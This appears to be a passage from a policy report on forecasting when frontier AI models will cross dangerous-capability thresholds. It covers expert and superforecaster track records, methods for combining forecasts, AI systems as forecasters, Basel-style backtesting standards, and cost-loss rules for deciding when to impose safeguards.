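Allowing for a break in the trend hardly changes the median, but it raises the chance of reaching a 64-hour threshold within the year from 2% to 12%. A company could reasonably postpone its safeguards at 2%, but doing so at 12% would be much harder to defend. The 25% chance of a break is based on a single past event, so the forecaster should also publish results for other values. A 10% chance of a break gives a 6% chance of crossing the threshold, and a 50% chance gives 22%.

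## Using expert judgement and combined forecasts

For some thresholds, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. A saturated benchmark no longer shows how fast models are improving, and nobody has years of data on how much AI helps people make biological weapons. In these cases, forecasters can ask people for probabilities and combine the answers, but this method produces a number for almost any question, including questions nobody knows enough to answer.

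### Track records on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier forecasting questions. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by September 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

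| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But rapid progress in language models drove all of them, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

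Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat the trend, and the evidence that it beat "no change" was weak. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. "No change" would have failed badly on the AI results. Where a usable trend exists, a panel should still have to show that it improves on the trend forecast.

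The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would cross a capability threshold in biology. Most of the experts expected 2030 or later, but models crossed it in early 2025. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by that forecast would have been about five years late.

The institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which answers new questions roughly every month. It began with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast in April and May 2026 what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours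 among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' forecast implied a doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run pace. METR's newer estimate, already available to the panelists, was that 50% horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. If 80% horizons grew at that pace, 1.5 hours would become almost 6 hours by the end of December. Most panelists forecast well below this trend.

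### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly forecasting survey, where Cotra registered predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the survey's organisers, compares the 421 participants' median forecasts with the outcomes. AI Digest recruited the participants mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

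| Question | Latest value, including o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
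| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | About $30 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" would have been. But the median combines forecasts made with different information. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. They therefore knew about o3's jump on FrontierMath, and the others did not. Organisers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same short window, or by publishing separate medians for forecasts made before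 and after a major announcement.

The participants did worse on the questions closest to governance thresholds. Among the benchmarks scored in percentages, their largest error was on Cybench. Some who explained their answers had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. The participants also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the group's accuracy, and each depended on a company's decision as well as on its model. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

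The 2026 survey closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions run to the end of the year, so the organisers have no final results yet.

### The direction of the errors

Most experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) adds further cases from 18 months of forecasts. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the same milestone in the summer of 2025. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in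 September 2026.

These errors do not seem to come from general pessimism about technology. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who underestimated AI expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Other groups were too optimistic about AI. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little early, and that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found mixed results in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, with OpenAI's revenue slightly ahead of the forecast and its valuation behind. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, four had failed, including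 claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The choice of forecasts affects such results, because a list of famous bold claims will make forecasters look too optimistic and a list of benchmarks that models have since saturated will make them look too cautious.

The timing of a review can also exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. When Todd compared forecasts in October 2026, the superforecasters' end-of-year figure of $90 billion for OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was already too low, because revenue had reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion, and nobody could show that it was too high until the year ended. The Olympiad question has the same problem, since it asked in which year AI would succeed and resolved in 2025 only because AI succeeded early.

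The underestimates are too large and too common to be explained by selection alone. The tournament's organisers chose their benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and the 2025 survey had a fixed end date. But many of the misses share a cause, the faster progress that began in 2024, so they can't show that experts will also underestimate progress over the next few years. Moving every expert forecast a year earlier would mean assuming that progress will keep exceeding expectations. It would be more reasonable to widen the range, mostly towards earlier dates, and to ask panelists to explain any forecast that falls below the current trend.

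### Combining five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters give the probability that a model will cross a threshold within a year as 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%. The median is 20% and the average is 29%. To average log-odds, one converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), takes the mean and converts back:

(−2.94 − 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.85 + 1.39)/5 = −1.20, which is a probability of 23%

The methods respond differently to extreme answers. If the most sceptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20% and the average falls only to 28%, but the log-odds result falls to 12%. An answer of 0% would make the log-odds result zero, however confident the others were. Log-odds therefore suit a group whose members choose small probabilities carefully. The median is safer when some people answer carelessly or want to move the result, but it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts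 are, so it would still be 20% if the highest forecast were 21% instead of 80%.

Whatever the outcome, the Brier score of an averaged forecast equals the forecasters' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. In the example, if no model crosses the threshold, the five forecasters score 0.157 on average and their combined forecast scores 0.084. If a model does cross, the figures are 0.577 and 0.504. Averaging improves the score by 0.072 in both cases, and it helps more when forecasters disagree more. The combined forecast can still score worse than the best individual, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

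Past scores can help identify better forecasters. One simple method weights each person by 1 divided by their past Brier score. If the five have past scores of 0.20, 0.20, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, the weights are 5, 5, 8, 8 and 4, and the weighted average is 26.5%. If the last forecaster, who said 80%, had instead scored 0.10, the average would be 35%. But when only a few questions have resolved, such a difference in scores may be luck. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and short-term accuracy did not predict what people believed about long-term risks. Equal weights are a sensible default until each forecaster has a substantial record on similar questions.

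Choosing which forecasters to combine matters more when their quality varies widely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a team of the ten best AI bots trailed a team of professional human forecasters by a negligible 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Most of the 274 bots evidently made the combined forecast less accurate.

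Combining intervals needs more care. Suppose two forecasts of next year's time horizon are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with 80% intervals of 10 to 20 hours and 40 to 80 hours. Averaging the ends on that scale gives 20 to 40 hours, a range that both forecasters consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give each outcome produces an 80% interval of about 11 to 71 hours, which preserves their disagreement. The chance of passing 64 hours is 0.1% with the first method and 16% with the second. A company deciding whether to prepare for a 64-hour threshold should use the second method, because one of its two forecasters puts the chance of a crossing at about 32%.

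### Agreement and shared information

Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. Suppose five people all start from a base rate of 20%, and each then sees evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. If all five saw the same chart, the group should say 30%. If each saw an independent piece of evidence, someone who knew all five pieces would estimate 79%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 1.71, raising them from 0.25 to 3.7. The five forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever combines them has to ask what each person knew.

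Shared information also limits how much a larger panel helps. If each forecaster's error is typically one doubling, the average of five independent forecasts would typically miss by 0.45 doublings. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average would miss by 0.82, and adding an unlimited number of such forecasters would only reduce that to 0.77. AI experts read the same papers, follow the same METR charts and lack the same private data, so a panel of 300 may be barely more accurate than a panel of ten. Recruiting people with different information, such as chip buyers or professional hackers, should help more than recruiting people similar to the existing panelists. Panelists should also write down their forecasts and reasons before they see anyone else's.

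EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### A staff survey as threshold evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic judged the model's capability mainly by surveying 16 staff, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reviewed the report and considered the survey weak evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

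Suppose 15 people answer such a survey, and all say that a model cannot replace a junior researcher. Even if they were a random sample of the company's researchers, up to 18% of those researchers might disagree, because with 18% disagreeing, all 15 people sampled would still answer "no" about 5% of the time (0.82^15). Counting a missing answer as a sixteenth "no" lowers that limit only to 17%, but the miscount matters more if the person didn't answer because they were unsure or disagreed.

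The larger problem is that colleagues share information and interests, which adding respondents would not change. They use the same model on similar projects, hear the same opinions, and work for a company that faces extra duties if the answer is yes. The share of staff who say "no" is also not the probability that the model lacks the capability. If one engineer has found a way to make the model do a colleague's job, that engineer may be right and the other 15 wrong.

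A yes/no question about whether a model can replace people would miss a model that does half their work. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic could also learn whose judgement to trust by asking staff, over a few rounds, for probabilities of events it can check, such as whether the model will finish at least half of a named list of projects without help by the end of the quarter.

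METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests suggested the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. If METR had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

### The EU proposal for combined forecasts

The EU's Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, brings together companies that have signed the Code of Practice. In March 2026, it discussed having all providers answer the same forecasting questions twice a year and publishing anonymised combined results. The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. Neither CADE's report on the July meeting nor its *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions the idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the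 AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum in November, but its account of the presentation does not mention combined forecasts either.

Each company defines its own tiers for the Code's timeline estimates, a weakness the proposal would fix. If the companies all answered the same questions, the AI Office could compare their answers with each other and over time. The companies also know things that outside panels don't, such as how their unreleased models perform.

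Anonymity makes it easier for companies to be honest. A company that publicly gave an 80% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold might alarm investors, help its competitors or invite lawsuits. But anonymity is hard to guarantee because, according to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. If five companies gave the five forecasts in the earlier example and the AI Office published the average, any four of them could pool their forecasts and work out the fifth. Publishing the median would reveal less, but it could also hide the most important forecast, because the company at 80% might be furthest ahead and have test results that the other four have never seen.

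A change in which companies answer could also look like a change in opinion. If the company at 80% skipped the next round and the others repeated their forecasts, the average would fall from 29% to 16% and the median from 20% to 15%. The AI Office should therefore publish how many companies answered each round, and compare two rounds using only the companies that answered both.

The biggest drawback of anonymity is that nobody can hold a forecaster to a track record. A company that wants to discourage regulation could report low probabilities every time without damaging its reputation, and no one could give its answers less weight. A proper scoring rule doesn't help unless someone can connect the scores to the company. The AI Office could keep most of the benefit of anonymity by giving each company a permanent code, keeping the list of names confidential and publishing scores by code once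 the questions resolve. With so few companies, it might have to delay even the coded scores by a year or two. The office could also check each company's answers against the timeline estimates in that company's own framework, which the office already receives unredacted.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to be useful on a panel. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about real-world events, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison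 depends on a statistical adjustment.

Some of this accuracy may come from copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasts, points out that one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price. A panel that includes both the market and an AI system that copies it counts the same opinion twice. Most questions about dangerous capabilities have no market to copy, so performance on ForecastBench may overstate how well AI systems would answer them.

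AI forecasters also tend to be overconfident about quantities. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles and let them search older news. The models gave a 90% interval for each answer. These intervals contained the outcome 79.1% of the time for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2. Models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000.

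If errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the interval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to contain the true value 90% of the time, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so today's best models may need less widening. Anyone using an AI forecaster should estimate how much to widen its intervals from that model's resolved forecasts, ideally on similar quantities.

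Catastrophes are too rare for that check. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026, on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model does its own research, but the models were trained on much of the same text and can find the same web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with separate sources.

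## How much verification to require before relying on a forecast

Whether a capability forecast comes from a trend, a panel or an AI system, a company or regulator has to decide how much testing it needs before anyone relies on it. No AI regulator appears to have set a pass mark. Bank regulators published one in 1996 for forecasts of trading losses, and it has since been used during two financial crises.

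### The Basel traffic-light test

Every day, large banks forecast how much they could lose on their trading the next day. The forecast, known as value at risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors use it to set how much capital the bank must hold, so a bank that underestimates its risk holds too little. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), supervisors check these forecasts by counting exceptions, which are days when the loss was larger than the forecast, over the last 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model will average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

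The count varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability that an accurate model has exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(*k*) = (250 choose *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

An accurate model, which covers 99% of days, has a 0.99^250, or 8.1%, chance of zero exceptions in 250 days. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more about 11% of the time. A poor model that covers only 97% of days, and so has three times as many exceptions as it should, still has four or fewer 12.8% of the time. If supervisors failed models only at seven or more exceptions, they would fail 1.4% of accurate models and pass 37.5% of the poor ones.

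No single pass mark keeps both errors small, so the Committee chose three zones. The yellow zone starts at the number of exceptions where an accurate model's chance of having that many or fewer first reaches 95%. The red zone starts where that chance first reaches 99.99%.

| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model | Model covering 98% of days | Model covering 97% of days | Capital multiplier (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
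| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 4 |

A green result triggers no response. In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital, unless the bank can prove that its model is sound. The increase is meant to bring the model's coverage back up to 99% of days. For example, five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98%. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, covering 99% takes a loss estimate 1.14 times as large, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the bank must start improving its model immediately. The Committee allowed leniency only in the most extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in the markets that causes many exceptions at once.

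The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the same zone boundaries. Its *Internal models approach* now calls the yellow zone amber and sets the multiplier between 1.5 and 2. Supervisors can also ban a model in the red zone. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. Each trading desk must also pass its own test: a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's model. These limits are lenient, since an accurate model would average 2.5 and about 6 exceptions, respectively.

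Countries are adopting the revised rules at different speeds. According to the banking industry group AFME (2026), the rules apply in the EU from 1 January 2027, with an adjustment that offsets any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029. The European Commission expects Britain to apply the part on banks' own models from 2028. It also notes that the United States proposed its version again in March 2026 without a starting date.

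### The test in two crises

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed a weakness in this kind of test. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied the daily loss forecasts of five large US banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the forecasts. Most of the forecasts were about twice as large as necessary, partly because the banks counted fee income in their profits but not in their forecasts. During the crisis, losses exceeded the forecasts on 2.7% to 10% of days, and those days came in clusters. The forecasts took months to adjust to the more volatile markets.

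Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, because years of overcautious forecasts offset the failures in the crisis. A one-year window avoids some of this averaging but still detects the problem only after the losses. Even a bank with an exception rate of 10% takes 100 trading days on average to reach the red zone. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* (Tran and Tran) found a similar pattern at seven large international banks. The Risk.net article *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions could not predict which banks would get into trouble.

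The COVID-19 market crash in March 2020 caused the opposite problem. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that many US banks had exceptions at the same time, which would have raised their capital requirements by $3.3 billion during the crash. Regulators first froze the multipliers and later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March.

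They reasoned that the markets had caused the exceptions, not the models. The nine most important banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. Abboud and colleagues applied a simple statistical model, which adjusts daily to recent market swings, to a basic portfolio of shares and bonds, and it had six. For the 2008 crisis, however, O'Brien and Szerszen found that a model of the same type had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and that its exceptions did not cluster. The banks therefore had a much better excuse for their exceptions in 2020 than in 2008.

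A regulator could judge a missed capability forecast by comparing it with what other reasonable methods predicted. If they all missed a sudden acceleration, the miss is weak evidence about one forecaster's competence. Doing worse than a trend that was already public is stronger evidence against the forecaster. Either way, the miss should stay in the record used to set the width of future intervals, because another acceleration could come.

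### Guidance without a pass mark

Bank regulators also give advice on models that they can't test against 250 daily outcomes. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no numerical pass mark. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the OCC, another of the three agencies, confirms that banks face no criticism for departing from the guidance. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it is useful here only as an analogy.

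The guidance ties the amount of checking to how much depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. A bank may need to do little more than list and monitor a minor model, but it should test an important one rigorously. The reviewers should have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. If a bank urgently needs a model before the checks are complete, it can use the model with limits or closer monitoring. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend comparing its output with what happened. The same check would apply to a panel of AI experts.

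The agencies also ask banks to consider whether several models share data or assumptions. Many AI forecasts do, so five companies could each have a well-checked forecast and still all be wrong for the same reason.

### The same arithmetic with 20 forecasts

Capability forecasters have far fewer outcomes to check their forecasts against than banks do. Suppose a forecaster has made 20 independent forecasts, each with a 90% prediction interval. A well-calibrated method will average two misses. If a regulator fails any method with five or more misses, the binomial formula gives a well-calibrated one a 4% chance of failing. But a method whose intervals contain only 75% of outcomes has just a 59% chance of failing.

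The Basel percentages would put the yellow zone at four to seven misses and the red zone at eight or more.

| Misses in 20 | Method with 90% coverage | Method with 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Green: 0 to 3 | 86.7% | 22.5% |
| Yellow: 4 to 7 | 13.3% | 67.3% |
| Red: 8 or more | 0.04% | 10.2% |

A yellow result could lead to wider intervals, just as it leads to a larger multiplier for a bank. Five misses in 20 suggest 75% coverage. If errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be 1.43 times as wide to reach 90%.

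These figures assume that forecasts miss independently of each other, but capability forecasts often miss together. The next table shows what happens to the five-miss test if forecasts come in groups that always miss or succeed together.

| 20 forecasts | Good method wrongly failed | Method with 75% coverage caught |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.3% | 59% |
| Ten groups of two | 7.0% | 47% |
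| Five groups of four | 8.1% | 37% |

With five groups of four forecasts, the test makes more errors of both kinds. The regulator could reduce false failures to below 1% by failing a method only if it misses at least nine times, but would then catch only 10% of the poor methods. Real forecasts are rarely this strongly correlated, so the actual increase in errors should be smaller.

The number of independent forecasts needed for a useful test depends on how bad a method the regulator wants to catch. To fail a good method at most 5% of the time and catch a poor one 80% of the time, the approximate number is:

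*n* = ((1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)))/(*b* − *a*))²

Here *a* is the miss rate of a good method and *b* is the miss rate of a poor one. For 90% intervals, *a* is 0.10. By this formula, catching a method with 75% coverage takes about 33 forecasts, but in practice it takes 40 because misses come in whole numbers. If the regulator fails any method that misses at least eight of 40 forecasts, it wrongly fails 4% of good methods and catches 82% of those with 75% coverage. Catching a method with 80% coverage takes about 70 forecasts, and catching one with 85% coverage takes about 250.

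METR introduced the time horizon metric in March 2025, so only one full forecast period has passed for year-ahead forecasts of it. At one independent outcome a year, collecting forty would take until 2065. Forecasts over shorter periods produce outcomes faster, but a good record three months ahead is weak evidence about accuracy a year ahead. Backtests can add older outcomes, but knowledge of later events may leak into the forecasts.

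Regulators can learn more from a small sample by counting only the misses that matter for safety, which are outcomes above the forecast interval. A calibrated 90% interval should have 5% of outcomes above it. If a regulator fails methods with four or more such misses in 20 forecasts, it will wrongly fail a calibrated method 1.6% of the time. It will fail a method with 75% coverage whose misses are all underestimates 77% of the time, compared with 59% if it counts misses on both sides and sets the threshold at five. Most errors in AI forecasts since 2022 have been underestimates, so this test is sensible, provided the regulator chooses it before seeing the results.

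Counting misses also can't reveal intervals that are too wide. The banks had very few misses before 2007 because their estimates were far too high. A regulator should therefore combine any count of misses with a proper score and a reference forecast.

### A graded standard

Few capability forecasts could pass a strict statistical test today, but not every use of a forecast requires it to pass one. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation take an action only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold. The organisation sets the threshold in advance, according to the stakes and which error would be worse. If its confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, add other protections or put off the decision.

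Srivastava and Sah offer no data or specific thresholds, and the outcome of their rule depends on which action has to be justified. When evidence is weak, a company goes without safeguards if it has to justify adding them, but keeps them if it has to justify going without them. In the yellow zone, the Basel Committee made the bank prove that its model is sound. For dangerous AI capabilities, the company should likewise have to justify going without safeguards, since it knows most about its models and gains from releasing them.

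The standard below is new and combines the bank rules with the evidence on AI forecasts. No regulator has adopted it. It requires more verification when a wrong forecast could do more harm.

| Requirement | Planning | Triggering further tests | Imposing safeguards | Ruling safeguards unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dated copy with resolution criteria | Dated copy that the forecasters can't alter | Copy deposited with the regulator, with a review date | Copy deposited before the deciding tests, listing results that would reverse the decision |
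| Backtest | None | One past date, if data exist | Several past dates, looking as far ahead as the safeguard takes to build | Fewer than eight misses in 40 roughly independent 90% intervals |
| Reference comparison | Current trend shown alongside | None, since the trend alone can trigger tests | At least about as accurate as "no change" and the trend | Clearly more accurate than both, including after a change of pace |
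| Error analysis | List of the main errors | Check for errors that could hide capability | Size and direction of each error, and a second method | Worst plausible combination of errors still leaves the model below the threshold |
| Outside check | A colleague who did not make the forecast | Someone outside the team building the model | An independent expert with access to the data | An independent team that repeats the main tests and can refuse approval |

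A planning forecast helps a company decide when to hire security staff or start designing a safeguard. The company can easily revise these plans, so the main requirement is a clear record that lets staff learn from their errors.

Further tests also need little justification, because they produce the evidence the company lacks. If a simple trend suggests that a model could reach a threshold before the next scheduled assessment, the company should test earlier, even if its experts disagree with the trend.

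Imposing safeguards can delay a release or take up a lot of computing power, so the forecast should have done reasonably well on past data. The outside check doesn't have to be finished before the safeguards begin. Under the US guidance, a bank that controls the risk can use a model before validation is complete. A company could similarly start with easily reversible safeguards while an expert reviews the forecast. The review date keeps these temporary safeguards from becoming permanent by default.

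A forecast used to rule safeguards unnecessary must meet the strictest requirements, because an error could leave a dangerous model unprotected. Even the 40-forecast test would pass 18% of methods with only 75% coverage, so it can't be the only requirement. No one forecasting time horizons a year ahead can meet that requirement yet. For now, a company should base such a decision on thorough tests of the model and use a forecast only to cover the short period until the next test.

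A company doesn't need a long forecasting record to justify waiting for the next test if the model is very far from the threshold. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour, the threshold is 64 hours (six doublings away), and the next test is in 30 days. At the fastest pace METR estimated in January 2026, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would grow by about a third of a doubling before the test. Even progress ten times as fast would add only 3.4 doublings. The company does still need to be confident that the one-hour measurement isn't far too low.

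### The objection that strict standards leave no forecast

Critics could object that strict verification standards would leave regulators with no forecast while capabilities keep advancing. Banks' experience gives this some support. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect banks to use their own models only slightly more even after a planned reform. If AI regulators accepted only forecasts with 40 independent outcomes, they could wait decades for one.

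A trading desk whose risk model fails its tests has to calculate its capital with the standard formula. AI regulators could similarly publish a default forecast, such as the current trend with intervals based on its past errors, and apply it whenever a company's own forecast fails. The company would then have a reason to develop a better forecast. The default would need regular updating, and companies would have to accept that it may sometimes require safeguards earlier than their own experts would.

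The graded standard also relies on the broader claim that weak verification can justify caution but not reassurance. A poorly tested forecast that a model may soon become dangerous is a reason to look more closely, but a similarly weak forecast that it won't is no reason to stop looking. This is because a mistaken warning wastes some resources, while mistaken reassurance may leave people exposed to serious harm.

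This reply is convincing only when caution causes little disruption. Suppose a company checks ten thresholds every quarter, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm. It will have about four false alarms a year. A week of extra testing after each one is easy to accept. But if each leads to a three-month pause, the company will spend about 65% of its time paused unnecessarily, because the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.9^10. A pause also delays useful work, including work on defences against the same threats.

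If the errors were correlated, false alarms would happen together, as they did for the banks in March 2020. The company would then pause less often, but it could have to put several safeguards in place at once, when its security staff are busiest.

The consequences of false alarms can also distort forecasts. Abboud and colleagues point out that banks have an incentive to overestimate their risk because underestimating it costs them more. Forecasters judged only on missed crossings would have the same incentive, which is another reason to score every forecast. But if warnings automatically led to long pauses, companies would have a strong incentive to forecast low probabilities.

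The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strong for extra tests and for safeguards that a company can start quickly and later reverse. It is much weaker for a long pause. A long pause should require the full set of checks for imposing safeguards, unless the possible harm is so great that waiting for the checks would be reckless.

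## Choosing when a forecast should trigger action

Once a company has a forecast it is willing to rely on, it has to decide how likely a threshold crossing must be before it acts. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not is usually a mistake, because the burden of many precautions is far smaller than the harm they prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

For about a century, meteorologists have studied when a forecast should trigger action. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains their simplest model, in which a user can either pay C for a precaution or risk a loss of L.

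| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × L on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. The user should therefore act when:

*p* > C/L

If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the trigger is a forecast probability of 1/20, or 5%. Most of the resulting precautions will be unnecessary. At a forecast of 6%, for example, 94 out of 100 precautions will be unnecessary, but all 100 together will cost 100 and prevent losses of 120.

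Real triggers are often this low. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from several industries: 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

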